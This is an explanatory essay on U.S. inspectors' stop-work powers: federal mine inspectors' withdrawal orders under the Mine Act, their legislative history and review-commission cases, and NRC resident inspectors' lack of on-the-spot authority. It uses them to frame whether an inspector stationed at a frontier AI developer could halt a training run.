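# Inspectors' power to halt operations on the spot: mines, nuclear plants and AI developers

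## What it means for an inspector to stop work

Stop-work power is the legal authority to make an operator stop an activity immediately, before any hearing. In the United States, a federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out on his or her own authority. A resident inspector, a federal official based at the nuclear plant he or she inspects, has no such power over the reactor and must report a serious hazard to superiors, who decide whether to issue an order. The country has run both systems for about half a century. Their record bears on the newer question of whether an inspector stationed at a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, should be able to halt work there.

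### The next ten minutes

Suppose a mine inspector's detector shows 5 percent methane in a working section of an underground coal mine. Coal gives off methane, and at about that concentration in air a spark can set it off. The inspector can order the area cleared within minutes under section 107(a) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (the Mine Act), in Title 30 of the U.S. Code. An inspector who finds an imminent danger must determine how far it extends and order the operator to withdraw everyone from that area, except a few people whom the Act exempts. Section 107(a) does not require her to call her office first. Under the *Citation and Order Writing Handbook* (2025) of her agency, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), she gives the order aloud as soon as she sees the danger and writes it up afterwards.

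International Coal News, a trade publication, reported one such case at the Mammoth No. 2 Gas mine, where company and MSHA staff measured 5 percent methane while the mine was out of production after a roof fall. MSHA issued an imminent-danger order, everyone left the affected area, and the operator adjusted the ventilation until the gas cleared.

A resident inspector in a reactor's control room might read the operators' logbook and doubt that a backup cooling pump would start in an emergency. In ten minutes, he can tell the plant's operators and telephone his superiors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC, residents promptly bring significant safety issues to the operators and to NRC management, and the agency then considers whether enforcement is warranted. If the reactor does shut down in those ten minutes, the plant's own staff will almost certainly have shut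 it down. They may have no choice, since a reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which require the operator to shut down within set times when stated equipment fails or limits are not met.

The NRC can demand immediate action from a nuclear plant, including a shutdown, but an individual inspector at the plant does not have the agency's powers. *Walking the Beat With a Nuclear Patrolman*, a 1996 article in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that resident inspectors could not impose a fine or even issue a notice of violation, which the newspaper compared to a traffic ticket.

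Methane at 5 percent is the more urgent finding because it needs only a spark to explode, while a doubtful backup pump matters only if something else fails first. That difference may explain some of the gap in inspectors' powers, but it is far from obvious that it explains all of it.

### The two agencies

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the US Labor Department, inspects coal, metal and nonmetal mines, including government-owned ones, and the mills that process their output. Its inspectors are federal officials and authorized representatives of the Secretary of Labor. They visit mines rather than being stationed at them. MSHA's *Program Policy Manual* sets a minimum of four inspections a year of each entire underground mine, two of each surface mine, and one of each surface mine that operates only intermittently. With limited exceptions, the Mine Act forbids giving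 the operator advance notice of an inspection.

*Filling the Gaps* (2026), a report on silica dust sampling by the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center, an advocacy group, covers 89 active underground coal mines and 89 completed inspections. Inspectors spent 27,554 hours on site, or about 310 hours per inspection. They therefore spend a lot of time at underground coal mines, but nobody from MSHA is there between visits or on many shifts during them.

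The NRC licenses and inspects civilian reactors and regulates other civilian uses of nuclear material. It stations its own employees as resident inspectors at operating plants, reactors under construction and certain fuel facilities. They watch tests and repairs, walk through the plant, read records of how its staff fixed earlier problems, and take safety complaints from workers. Each operating plant has at least two. In December 2022 the NRC put the total at about 150 and described the rules meant to keep them independent. Inspectors may spend no more than seven years at any one plant, must disclose earlier relationships with its staff, and are discouraged from joining social activities that include plant employees.

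The NRC is changing how it inspects nuclear plants, but the changes do not give resident inspectors the power to stop a reactor. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved a revised inspection programme that, by its own estimate, cuts baseline inspection hours by 38 percent while keeping at least two residents at every operating plant. Inspectors will work remotely where documents and interviews are enough, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The residents' managers work in four regional offices, and the American Nuclear Society's *NRC reorganization update* (2026) described a plan to make all four report to a single new inspection office.

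### What stop-work power is not

An inspector stops work by requiring the operator to cease an activity without waiting for a hearing. An inspector has *on-the-spot authority* if he or she can use this power while at the site, without approval from a superior or a court. Mine inspectors have this authority. The NRC can also stop work, but it reserves that power for officials above its resident inspectors.

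A mine inspection usually results in a citation, a written finding that the operator has broken a rule, with a deadline for fixing the problem. A citation does not by itself stop the mine. In an example MSHA gives its inspectors to follow, a guard on a conveyor pulley has lost three of its five mounting nuts and gapes open by five inches, so the miner who greases the pulley each week could get caught in it. The inspector describes the fault and sets a reasonable time for the repair. In the table from the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center, inspectors at the 89 mines found 2,895 violations and issued two imminent-danger orders.

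Inspectors issue imminent-danger orders in response to a danger, and unlike citations, these orders do not require a breach of the rules. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), the independent body that hears operators' challenges, considered an order at the Cottonwood Mine that alleged no violation, and recorded that the inspector issued no citation with it. MSHA accepts that an imminent danger can arise from natural causes without anyone having broken a standard. It also warns inspectors that they may not use these orders for "control purposes" when there is no imminent danger, however useful that might be.

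A fine penalizes a violation but lets the operator carry on, at least for the moment. An inspector who can order miners out of a section of a mine cannot start the daily penalty for an operator who ignores a repair deadline. Under MSHA policy, only a district manager may issue the notice that starts that penalty, and another office calculates the amount. The power to stop work therefore need not belong to the most senior person in an agency, and an inspector who holds it may still lack some lesser powers.

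A court injunction can halt work, but a judge has to grant it. Under section 108 of the Mine Act, the Secretary of Labor may sue in federal district court when an operator disobeys an order or keeps inspectors out, or when a pattern of violations amounts to a continuing hazard. MSHA sends such cases from the district to a headquarters office, which sends them to government lawyers. This process is slow for a hazard such as gas, but it supports the inspector's power because her order is legally binding and she has no physical means of enforcing it. If the operator keeps the miners at work, she can issue a citation for the disobedience, and the Secretary can go to court.

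Licence suspension temporarily withdraws the permission an operation needs to run. Agencies use it in industries such as nuclear power, where nobody may run a plant without a licence, and impose it on the company that holds the licence. Some suspensions take effect only after the company has had a chance to respond. Others take effect immediately, so an agency that can impose them effectively has the power to stop work.

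A miner can also refuse to do something dangerous. The Mine Act protects miners from retaliation for doing so, and MSHA investigates their complaints. But a refusal withdraws only one person's labour, and the rest of the shift may carry on. The protection also comes afterwards, since the miner has 60 days to complain and the Secretary then has 90 days to decide whether the operator broke the law.

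Operators also have duties to stop that do not depend on any inspector. The federal rule *Actions for excessive methane* (eCFR) requires an operator to cut the power to electrical equipment in the affected area, with narrow exceptions, once methane in a working place reaches 1.0 percent. At 1.5 percent, nearly everyone must leave. Another rule, which the FMSHRC (2004) quoted in a case about mine ventilation, requires the operator to withdraw people from any imminent danger that the mine's own foreman finds. In the methane example, the operator should have cleared the section before the inspector gave her order. Her order is for cases where an operator has not noticed the danger, or has noticed it and kept cutting coal.

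### Five questions to ask of any power to halt work

Two agencies can both claim the power to stop work and mean quite different things by it. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. *Who decides?* It may be the inspector on the spot, a manager in a regional office, the head of an agency or a judge. Each step upward adds a second opinion and costs time.

2. *On what finding?* For the mine inspector the test is an imminent danger, roughly a condition likely to kill or seriously injure someone before anybody can put it right. Other powers require a proven violation, or a whole pattern of them.

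3. *Over what area or activity?* The mine inspector decides how far the danger reaches, and the written order must describe the area. A narrow order is cheaper to get wrong than one that closes the whole mine. An order to an AI developer would have no tunnel to rope off and would have to name an activity, such as a particular training run.

4. *When does the order take effect?* The U.S. Code contains both possible answers within section 107. An order under subsection (a) binds at once. Subsection (b) covers conditions that are not yet an imminent danger but that existing technology cannot cure, and there the inspector can only give notice. The Secretary investigates, offers a public hearing, and only then may order people out. It also matters whether a challenge suspends the order. For an imminent-danger order it does not, since neither the FMSHRC nor a court may grant temporary relief.

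5. *Who can lift it?* An authorized representative of the Secretary ends the order on determining that the danger has gone. In one case before the FMSHRC, MSHA issued an order over methane on February 13, 1990, and ended it on February 28, once the gas was beyond the explosive range. Ending an order because it has done its work is different from vacating it, which cancels the order itself. MSHA requires a district manager to approve every vacating of an imminent-danger order, so an inspector can close an area alone but cannot take the closure back alone. The operator, for its part, has 30 days to apply to the FMSHRC.

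The speed, scope and reversibility of a power to stop work can vary independently. A power might be quick to use and very hard to undo, or it might cover an entire plant but need five signatures. Asking only whether an inspector "can shut the place down" misses most of these differences.

### Being there, noticing, and being allowed to act

To halt work, an inspector must be on site when the danger arises (presence), notice it and understand what it is (detection), and have the legal power to act on it (authority). People who argue for stronger inspection often treat these three requirements as one, but extra strength in one does not make up for the lack of another.

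An inspector may be off site when an accident happens, even while an inspection is under way. When an accident occurred at the Rolling Thunder Mine in November 2025, MSHA had completed one regular inspection in September and had another in progress, but no inspector was on site. In March 2026 an inspector who was elsewhere heard of a fatal accident at another mine, drove there and issued an order at 2:40 p.m. MSHA recorded the order's purpose as keeping miners safe and preserving evidence. The inspector had all the authority he needed, but he arrived too late to prevent the death.

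Detection is harder to guarantee, because people can miss a danger even when they are standing next to it and looking for it. In another case before the FMSHRC, a roof fall had torn one of the curtains that steer fresh air through a coal mine. The section foreman tested the area at the start of the shift and again about 20 minutes before an inspector arrived, and found roughly 0.2 percent methane, a harmless level. The inspector then found enough gas to issue an order, while a machine was cutting coal about 40 feet away. The gas may have built up in the meantime, or the foreman may have tested a slightly different spot. After the order, the crew cut the power, and everyone left except the people repairing the ventilation.

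The resident inspector at a reactor is the clearest example of an inspector who works on site but cannot halt operations on the spot. He may know the plant better than any visiting mine inspector knows a mine, which improves the odds of detecting problems and gives his superiors firm evidence to act on. Inspectors on site can still miss problems, which is one reason to watch what happens with the NRC's cut in inspection hours. The residents will stay, but the agency as a whole will spend less time inspecting.

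The same distinctions apply to an "AI inspector", which here means a person who inspects an AI developer, rather than an AI system that carries out inspections. Regulators have begun to use AI as an aid, and the NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* includes a branch whose duties extend to using AI to inform how inspections are planned and conducted. The human inspector of an AI developer would have a desk at the company, and so would be present. Whether he or she could recognise a dangerous training run, and would have any authority to halt it, depends on the access and legal powers the position carries.

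## How mine inspectors gained the power to close mines, and the kinds of order they can give

Mine inspectors' power to halt work came late and in stages. When Congress set up the federal Bureau of Mines in 1910, coal mining was killing more than 2,000 people a year. The bureau could only do research and investigate, and its staff had no right to inspect a mine.

Congress gave federal inspectors the right to enter coal mines in 1941, the year after an explosion at Bartley, West Virginia, killed 91 miners. Inspectors could report what they found and recommend changes, but they had no power to make anyone comply (Forbes, *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*, 1954).

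### Centralia No. 5

In March 1947 a coal dust explosion in the Centralia No. 5 mine in Illinois killed 111 miners. Fine coal dust burns violently when it is stirred into the air and ignited, so mines clear it away and spread powdered limestone or similar rock over what remains. Driscoll Scanlan, the state's inspector for the district, had reported the dust for years, and the company had done little about it. A year before the explosion, officers of the local union had written to the governor, begging him to save their lives by making the state's mines department enforce the law.

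The journalist John Bartlow Martin reconstructed the story in Harper's Magazine in 1948. By his account, Scanlan could have closed the mine but did not, because he expected the head of the department, Robert Medill, to fire him and appoint a more pliable inspector. That explanation is Scanlan's own, and he had good reason to defend himself when he gave it. But it is plausible, since an inspector takes a risk by closing a mine against his boss's wishes.

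Federal inspectors had also visited Centralia No. 5 under the 1941 Act, but they could only make recommendations. A new statute could give them the power to close mines. Scanlan already had that power but was afraid to use it because of his employer, and no wording about withdrawal orders would have changed that.

### From disasters to any serious danger

Later in 1947, Congress passed the first federal safety standards for bituminous coal and lignite mines. According to MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*, an inspector could notify the operator and the state of a violation, but the law had no enforcement provisions and expired after a year.

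The *Federal Coal Mine Safety Act* (1952) introduced the first federal withdrawal orders, after an explosion at West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 miners. It told inspectors to order people out at once if they found a danger of a mine explosion, a fire, a flood, or an accident to the trains and hoists that carry miners, and the accident was likely to happen immediately or before anyone could remove the danger. Loose roof above a single miner was not grounds for an order, however likely it was to kill him. The Act also did not cover strip mines, or any mine that regularly employed 14 or fewer people underground.

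An inspector could also order people out over a violation that the operator had failed to correct in time, but Congress was much more cautious about this power. In a state with an approved plan for joint inspections, the federal inspector needed the agreement of a state inspector. If the state inspector refused, the operator or either inspector had 24 hours to ask for an independent one. The chief judge of the federal district court then had five days to appoint an engineer with experience of the coal industry, who had five more days to visit the mine. A disputed order could therefore take about eleven days. Orders about an impending disaster did not need a state inspector's agreement.

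The bureau rarely used the slower power, an order for failure to correct a violation, according to McCulloch's *Enforcement of Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Regulations* (2019). An operator who was making any effort at all was usually safe from such an order. The article dates from the mid-1970s, although its online edition is dated 2019. McCulloch was an Interior Department lawyer, and his criticism is easier to believe because it concerns his own department's past practice.

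In 1966, Congress extended the law to cover small underground coal mines. It also let inspectors order people out when an operator repeatedly broke certain rules through negligence. A separate Act that year let inspectors issue withdrawal orders in metal and nonmetal mines.

In November 1968, 78 miners died in a disaster near Farmington, West Virginia. The Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 (the Coal Act) dropped the list of disasters and gave "imminent danger" its present, broader meaning, so that a threat to a single miner was enough. The Act also removed the state inspector's veto, covered surface coal mines, introduced the four yearly inspections of underground coal mines, and set fines for all violations. MSHA credits this law with authorizing inspectors to shut down mines over life-threatening hazards, although they had already held a narrow form of that power for 17 years.

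The Mine Act of 1977 followed a fire that killed 91 people at the Sunshine silver mine in Idaho in 1972 and two explosions that killed 26, including three federal inspectors, at the Scotia coal mine in Kentucky in 1976. Congress put coal and other mines under one statute, and added orders against operators with a pattern of violations and orders that remove untrained miners. It also created the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC) and moved the inspectors from the Interior Department to the Labor Department. Interior had already separated them from the Bureau of Mines in 1973, because the bureau was also responsible for developing mineral resources, which looked like a conflict of interest. This comes closer to Scanlan's problem than anything in the withdrawal provisions.

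These powers have hardly changed since 1977. The U.S. Code lists no later amendment to section 104, which contains most of the withdrawal orders. The latest amendment it lists to section 103, which covers inspections and accidents, came in 2006, after an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia. That amendment gave operators 15 minutes to report a death, or an injury or entrapment that could well be fatal.

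It is hard to tell whether the stronger powers saved lives. MSHA's history of the legislation records that deaths dropped sharply under the Mine Act, but Levine (2010), in *Coal Mine Safety and Health*, a report for Congress, concludes that it would be very difficult to separate out MSHA's share of the improvement. Deaths in coal mines fell almost continually from 1925 to 2005, so the decline began long before any federal inspector could close a mine. Over the same period the industry employed fewer people, moved much of its work to the surface and brought in machines that took miners away from the most dangerous spots.

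The agency also did not complete all the inspections that the Mine Act requires until the 2008 fiscal year, three decades after the Act passed. There were about 14,800 active mining operations to inspect that year, and Congress had paid for 170 more coal mine inspectors in 2006. Before the 2008 fiscal year, inspectors had ample power to close mines but inspected some of them too rarely to make full use of it.

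### Orders that need no imminent danger

Inspectors' best-known power is the imminent-danger order in section 107(a), but section 104 also requires them to order people out in several situations without an imminent danger. Most of these orders cover the area that a violation affects, and the inspector decides how far that area extends. A few people may stay or enter, such as those needed to fix the problem, officials whose duties take them there, and qualified representatives of the miners.

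*Failure to abate, section 104(b).* An inspector who returns after the repair deadline and finds the conveyor guard with the missing nuts still gaping must decide whether to give the operator more time. If she decides not to, she orders everyone out of the affected area until an inspector determines that the operator has fixed the guard. MSHA tells inspectors to discuss the deadline with the operator where practical, and to put the degree of danger to miners first when setting it. The operator therefore has a warning, a deadline and a chance to ask for an extension before losing any production.

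*Unwarrantable failure, section 104(d).* This order is for violations caused by an operator's unwarrantable failure, which the review commission defined in 1988 as "aggravated conduct constituting more than ordinary negligence". Inspectors look at how long the violation lasted, how obvious and serious it was, whether it had happened before, and whether the operator knew about it.

The order depends on an earlier citation. Suppose an inspector finds loose coal heaped along a conveyor and learns that the foreman has known about it for a week. She issues a citation recording that the violation is an unwarrantable failure and is "significant and substantial", which means roughly that it is reasonably likely to lead to a reasonably serious injury. Seven weeks later, she finds that the same foreman has ignored a broken gas monitor. Because this second unwarrantable failure falls within 90 days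 of the citation, she must order people out of the area it affects, even if the second violation is not significant and substantial.

After that, the 90-day limit no longer applies. Each further unwarrantable failure brings another order until an inspection of the mine finds no similar violation. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission describes such an operator as being on probation. If the operator disputes a later order, MSHA has to show that no clean inspection came in between. A genuine new owner normally does not inherit the probation, but a change of name does not end it.

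These orders can end within about an hour, as one did in a case that the FMSHRC heard. An inspector had issued it to White County Coal over an incident under unsupported roof, though he had not seen anyone under the roof himself. Withdrawing miners for an hour over something that has already happened does little to protect anyone on that shift. Such an order works mainly as a penalty, because it interrupts production and keeps the operator on probation.

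*Pattern of violations, section 104(e).* If a mine has a pattern of significant and substantial violations, MSHA notifies the operator in writing. If an inspector finds another such violation within 90 days of the notice, he must order people out of the area it affects, and he must do the same for each one that follows. The inspector does not have to show that the operator was careless. The pattern status ends only when an inspection of the entire mine finds no significant and substantial violations, which is hard for a large underground mine to achieve. Ogletree, a law firm that advises employers, warns that the status makes it extremely difficult to keep a mine operating.

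The Act leaves the criteria for a pattern of violations to the Secretary of Labor. For years, MSHA counted violations only once they had become final, so an operator could avoid a pattern notice while its contested citations waited at the review commission. Levine described this problem in 2010, when operators were contesting far more citations than before and Congress was asking what effect this had had at Upper Big Branch. In 2013, MSHA changed the rule so that it could count citations and orders when inspectors issued them. Inspectors had the same power under section 104(e) before the change, but they could not use it while the violations needed for a pattern notice were still being contested.

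An order under section 104(g) removes untrained miners rather than clearing a place. If an inspector finds a miner without the required safety training, she must declare him a hazard to himself and others and have him leave the mine until an inspector determines that he has been trained. The operator may not dismiss him for it or stop his pay. If eight miners have all missed their yearly refresher course, MSHA has the inspector write a single order for all eight. She may not issue a 104(g) order if the miners were trained and only the records are wrong.

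Miners also have a claim to compensation under section 111 when an MSHA order idles their mine or part of it. This helps inspectors who rely on miners to point out hazards, since miners would have less reason to talk if every closure cost them their wages.

The review commission can grant temporary relief from a section 104 order after holding a hearing, but it cannot grant such relief from an imminent-danger order. The distinction makes sense, because suspending an order about a missing guard for a few days is much less risky than suspending one about explosive gas.

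### When an operator refuses to comply

All these orders depend on the operator obeying them. Refusal is hardest to deal with when the operator won't let the inspector in, because she then cannot find anything to close. Under MSHA's procedure, the inspector explains the law and, if the operator still refuses, issues a citation with a suggested deadline of 30 minutes. If the operator still won't let her in after that, she issues a withdrawal order and writes "no area affected" on it.

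An order that withdraws no one from any area still puts the refusal on record and is a step toward a section 108 injunction. The judge sets the injunction's scope and decides when it ends. Under the procedure, an inspector who fears an assault should also leave the property and call her supervisor.

### After an accident: carbon monoxide at the M-Class mine

Inspectors have two further powers after an accident. Under section 103(j), where rescue and recovery work is necessary, an inspector may take any action he thinks appropriate to protect life, including directing the rescue himself. MSHA tells inspectors to give a section 103(j) order by telephone if they have not yet reached the mine. It also uses these orders to keep people away from an accident site and preserve the evidence. Once an inspector is present, section 103(k) lets him issue any orders he "deems appropriate" for anyone's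 safety, and the operator needs his approval for any plan to return the affected area to normal.

These are the broadest powers an inspector has. Neither requires a violation or is confined to the area of one. But both require an accident, and the central question in an Illinois case was what happens when the inspector is wrong about whether there was one.

On February 24, 2018, Mitchell Mullins was working with a crew filling a gap in the roof of the M-Class #1 coal mine. He felt dizzy soon after nine in the morning. Between ten and eleven the crew started a diesel compressor near him, and by 11:30 he had chest pains and trouble breathing. He left the mine at about three and went to hospital. At about 6:50 p.m. a doctor there phoned the local police, reported that Mullins had carbon monoxide poisoning, and recommended shutting the mine. The police called MSHA's hotline, which sent a report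 to the field office.

The field office supervisor telephoned a manager at the mine who had worked beside Mullins that day and whose gas detector had shown nothing unusual. The supervisor did not order anyone out, but he sent an inspector, Brandon Naas, who arrived at 10:43 p.m. Twelve minutes later, relying on the report, Naas suspended operations in the area under section 103(k). He then investigated. Neither the mine's monitors nor his own detector, which he took underground at about midnight, showed raised carbon monoxide. By 1:25 a.m. he had reopened the area.

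Work in one area had stopped for only two and a half hours, but on February 26 Naas also took the compressor out of service because it was the one piece of equipment that Mullins did not usually work near. MSHA wanted a plan to prevent exposure to carbon monoxide and rejected the operator's first one. The company contested the order on March 15 and asked for a quick hearing, which the judge refused. MSHA released the compressor on April 4, after 37 days. It never found a source of carbon monoxide or issued a citation.

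The judge later upheld the order because he found that Naas had reasonably relied on the information he had. In 2020 the review commission reversed that decision by three votes to two in *Secretary of Labor v. M-Class Mining, LLC*. Rajkovich, Young and Althen held that an "accident" must arise from some condition, practice or event in the mine, and that the evidence was overwhelmingly against such a cause. Mullins's first hospital test showed a blood carbon monoxide level of 4.8 percent, and a toxicologist testified without contradiction that symptoms begin above 15 percent. The doctor's diagnosis had reached MSHA through several intermediaries, and neither the doctor nor Mullins testified.

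The majority then decided that an honest mistake could not make the order valid, because the Act allows these orders "in the event of any accident", not whenever an inspector thinks there has been one. Rajkovich and colleagues added that an inspector with enough information to believe in good faith that an accident has happened may still issue an order. They said he will suffer no adverse consequences if he is wrong, but MSHA should then cancel the order quickly.

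Commissioner Traynor dissented, arguing that the commission should have judged the inspector by what he knew at the time, and that closing the area was then "the only reasonable course of action". He also warned that, on the majority's reading, a death with no known cause might not count as an accident, leaving inspectors unable to move the other miners out of danger. Commissioner Jordan thought the case was moot, since MSHA had ended the order long before. She pointed out that these orders were common and that the same mine had received 14 of them in 2018.

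Traynor's argument about that night is more convincing, and the majority did not really dispute it. A doctor had reported poisoning by a gas that could have been affecting other miners, and nobody could rule that out without checking. The majority's case is much stronger for the next five weeks, when MSHA kept the compressor despite finding nothing wrong with it. The inspector's quick decision cost the company very little. Most of the cost came from the slow process of reversing it, which involved several people, including the inspector.

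Review was even slower, and the commission issued its final decision about two and a half years after the order. When the Secretary of Labor asked the commission in September 2018 to dismiss the case as moot, it had too few members to consider the request. M-Class was wise to obey the order throughout, because the commission has held, in a case about an imminent-danger order, that an operator who disobeys an order can be liable even if the order later proves invalid.

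## The imminent-danger order: what the inspector must find

An inspector can issue an imminent-danger order without a violation, an earlier citation or an accident. She needs only to find that an imminent danger exists, so the scope of her power depends on how "imminent danger" is defined. Operators, judges and commissioners have argued over the term's meaning since the early 1970s.

### Section 107(a), clause by clause

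Under the U.S. Code, the inspector may find an imminent danger "upon any inspection or investigation" of a mine, and nobody else has to agree with her. Once she finds one, she "shall" issue an order, so her discretion lies in deciding whether the danger exists.

The inspector's written order must describe the dangerous conditions in detail and state the area the order covers. The inspector must sign it and give it to the operator promptly.

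The same people may stay in the area as under a section 104 order. The most useful are those who fix the problem, for example by hanging a curtain to clear gas.

An inspector can end the order only when both the danger and the conditions or practices that caused it are gone. If methane built up because a fan broke, clearing the gas is not enough while the fan is still broken. An inspector on the next shift may end or modify a colleague's order. MSHA can also cite the operator and propose a fine for the same conditions.

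### How soon is imminent?

Section 3(j) of the Mine Act defines an imminent danger as any condition or practice in a mine that "could reasonably be expected to cause death ...", meaning before someone can put it right.

The definition therefore compares how long the hazard might take to hurt someone with how long the repair will take. A section of roof that could fall this week easily fits the definition if it takes a month to secure, but it may not fit if a crew standing beside it can prop it up in one minute.

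Congress did not make the first of those times easier to judge. The Senate report on the 1969 Coal Act described situations so serious that a delay of a few minutes could be disastrous. The Senate report on the 1977 Act referred to an immediate danger of death or serious harm, but on the same page it urged inspectors and the review commission to read the power broadly.

Operators argued that the power covered only immediate dangers. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit rejected that argument in *Freeman Coal* (1974) and again in *Old Ben Coal* (1975). Jordan, Cohen and Nakamura summarised the *Freeman Coal* ruling in *Secretary of Labor v. Knife River Construction* (2016): the danger need not be immediate, but it must be serious enough that miners have to leave immediately.

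In *Rochester & Pittsburgh Coal* (1989), the commission held that inspectors need considerable discretion because they have to act quickly. It also told judges to consider whether a risk could cause serious harm "at any time", a phrase that soon caused problems at the Cottonwood Mine in Utah.

Cottonwood used two diesel scoops, 20-ton vehicles about 30 feet long, to haul material along its main roadways. The driver sat sideways on one side and could not see much of what was on the other. The scoops had been in some 15 accidents in about five years, mostly with parked pickup trucks, and none had caused a miner to miss a day's work. An MSHA inspector visited in May 1990, after a complaint that the scoops were an imminent danger, and concluded that the company had dealt with the problems or was working on them.

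MSHA's district manager then sent a second inspector, Jerry Lemon. Lemon had a miner walk alongside a scoop, four feet away on the blind side, and found that the driver could not see the miner for about 24 feet. Lemon ordered both scoops out of the mine. A judge upheld the order, finding that the scoops could cause serious harm at any time.

In *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company* (1991), the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission reversed the judge, who had taken its phrase "at any time" to mean at any time in the future. The Commission had meant "at any moment". An inspector does not have to put a percentage on the risk, but she must find that the condition has a reasonable potential to kill or seriously injure someone "within a short period of time".

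The commissioners thought Lemon's tests left out how people drove the scoops in practice. The company had fitted brighter lights, put strobe lights on most of its pickups, given the scoops right of way and banned parking in the roadways. Drivers sounded their horns at corners and got out to look when they were unsure. The blind spot was still a hazard, but Lemon could have issued a notice requiring safeguards, then a citation if the company ignored the notice.

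This reading fits the Act as a whole well. Miners work around many things that might eventually kill someone, and if all of them were imminent dangers, inspectors would hardly need the slower orders in section 104. The weakness is that the phrase "a short period of time" is not in the definition. A hazard that could kill someone within the next two months but would take three months to fix fits the words of section 3(j) but might fail the commission's test. The Secretary of Labor raised this objection in 2015, and the commissioners decided the cases before them without answering it.

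People at mines also struggle with the concept. For *Imminent danger* (2018), a National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health study, Eiter, Hrica and Willmer interviewed mine safety professionals, who had no systematic method for mineworkers to assess imminent dangers.

### Methane at 1.7 percent

Methane can explode when it makes up roughly 5 to 15 percent of the air, and it is most explosive at about 9 percent. The operator must begin withdrawing people at 1.5 percent. At 1.7 percent, the concentration would have to roughly triple before the gas could explode.

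MSHA inspector Don Jordan issued an imminent-danger order at that level on June 12, 1990, at the Golden Eagle Mine in Colorado. A foreman had already found the gas in a return entry, a passage that carries used air away from the coal face. He had ordered everyone out and blocked the way back in. A mechanic was on his way to cut the power when Jordan's party arrived. Jordan measured 1.7 percent in the return and at most 0.8 percent at the face, walked about 1,400 feet down the return taking more readings, and issued the order at 8:10 a.m. He wrote on the order that the managers had already taken steps to correct the condition.

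Jordan later testified that 1.5 percent methane in a return was not in itself an imminent danger. He had issued the order because he believed that much gas always required one. The commission vacated the order in August 1991. A legal-information site republished the decision as Ezel's *Wyoming Fuel Company (FMSHRC WEST 90-238-R)*.

The commissioners reasoned that the 1.5 percent rule sets out what operators must do, and this operator had complied. If an operator doesn't withdraw its miners, the inspector can issue a citation, and then a withdrawal order under section 104 if it still doesn't comply. But she can issue an imminent-danger order only if she finds an imminent danger. In 1973 an Interior Department appeals board had treated 1.5 percent in a working place as enough by itself for an imminent-danger order, but the commission declined to follow that decision.

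### Methane above 5 percent

An inspector's order is much easier to defend once the gas can explode. On September 30, 2015, the commission upheld two orders issued at Jim Walter Resources' No. 7 Mine in Alabama, where different inspectors had found explosive methane in holes in the roof. One decision was unanimous, and the other was three votes to two.

The unanimous decision concerned an order of February 14, 2011. The mine gave off more than a million cubic feet of methane a day, so the Act required a spot inspection every five working days. During one of these inspections, inspector Lee Getter noticed a cavity in the roof about 40 feet back from the coal face and had a miner raise a gas detector into it. The methane reading jumped to 4.6 percent, and the miner pulled the probe back to avoid damaging it. A second reading was 5.6 percent.

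A crew about 25 feet away was preparing to drive a bolt into loose rock, which throws off sparks, and a machine nearby was ready to start cutting coal. Getter also knew that the mine had a history of gas ignitions, including one in another section that day. He ordered people out. A bottle sample he took afterwards showed 9.11 percent methane, very close to the most explosive mixture.

The company argued that the order was redundant because the 1.5 percent rule already required it to withdraw its miners. In *Secretary of Labor v. Jim Walter Resources, Inc* (2015), Young, Nakamura and Althen answered that the company had been preparing to produce coal until Getter found the gas. They thought it would be odd if an operator could avoid an order by starting its own withdrawal as soon as an inspector pointed out the danger. At Golden Eagle, by contrast, the foreman had found the gas and cleared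 the area before any inspector knew about it.

The second order, of August 13, 2012, divided the commission. Inspector Larry McDonald found a cavity about seven feet long, five feet wide and two feet deep above a crosscut, a passage that links two parallel tunnels. He climbed onto a pallet of blocks and raised his detector into the cavity. The detector read more than 5 percent, and so did those of two men with him, one from the company and one from the miners' union.

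The cavity held about 70 cubic feet of air. At exactly 5 percent methane, it would contain about 3.5 cubic feet of the gas, which would have to spread through more than 350 cubic feet to fall below 1 percent. The miners diluted the methane by moving a ventilation curtain about 20 to 25 feet closer. The job took less than 20 minutes, and the gas cleared within 15 seconds once the curtain was in place.

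Nobody was working in the crosscut. The only ignition source the judge accepted was a Lo Trac, a supply vehicle that had no explosion-proof casing and could give off sparks. It was at least 200 feet away and out of service with a minor oil leak.

In *Secretary of Labor v. Jim Walter Resources, Inc* (2015), Commissioner Nakamura voted to uphold the order because the Lo Trac often delivered supplies to the crosscut and nothing prevented the company from using it again. He judged McDonald by what McDonald knew at the time. The detector had gone off its scale 14 inches below the top of the hole, so McDonald could not tell how much more gas was above it.

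Commissioners Jordan and Cohen also upheld the order, but they would have held that methane at 5 percent or more anywhere miners normally work or travel is enough to justify one, without the inspector having to look for a source of ignition. They pointed out that Congress had recognised in 1969 that such sources are always present in a coal mine.

Commissioners Young and Althen dissented, arguing that the Lo Trac could have set off the gas only if someone had put it back into service and driven it 200 feet up a crosscut that the operator was required to clear. It would also have had to get past the crew moving the curtain, spark just as it passed under the hole, and send that spark several feet upward, all in the few minutes before the gas cleared. They added that McDonald had delayed the repair, because he would not let anyone move the curtain until the power was off and miners were out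 of a wider area.

Young and Althen make a convincing case that an explosion was very unlikely. But they knew the repair had taken less than 20 minutes, whereas McDonald had to guess how long it would take, without knowing how much gas was above his detector. He had seen the curtain hanging nearby, so perhaps he could have guessed better. Even so, a short interruption in an empty crosscut was better than risking an explosion.

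Only two of the five commissioners accepted that explosive methane is enough by itself to justify an imminent-danger order, so the case did not make that a rule. In *Island Creek Coal* (1993), the commission had agreed that inspectors abused their discretion by issuing orders over explosive methane in a mined-out area without finding anything that could ignite it. It did not decide whether such orders would be justified if the gas were somewhere miners work.

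In *Cumberland Coal Resources* (2006), MSHA had directed an inspector to issue an order whenever methane at certain measuring points rose above 4.5 percent. He issued two, at 4.8 and 5 percent. The commission vacated both because he had not made a reasonable investigation of his own and the directive had left him no room for judgement. A federal appeals court affirmed the decision in 2008, so a superior cannot make the finding on an inspector's behalf.

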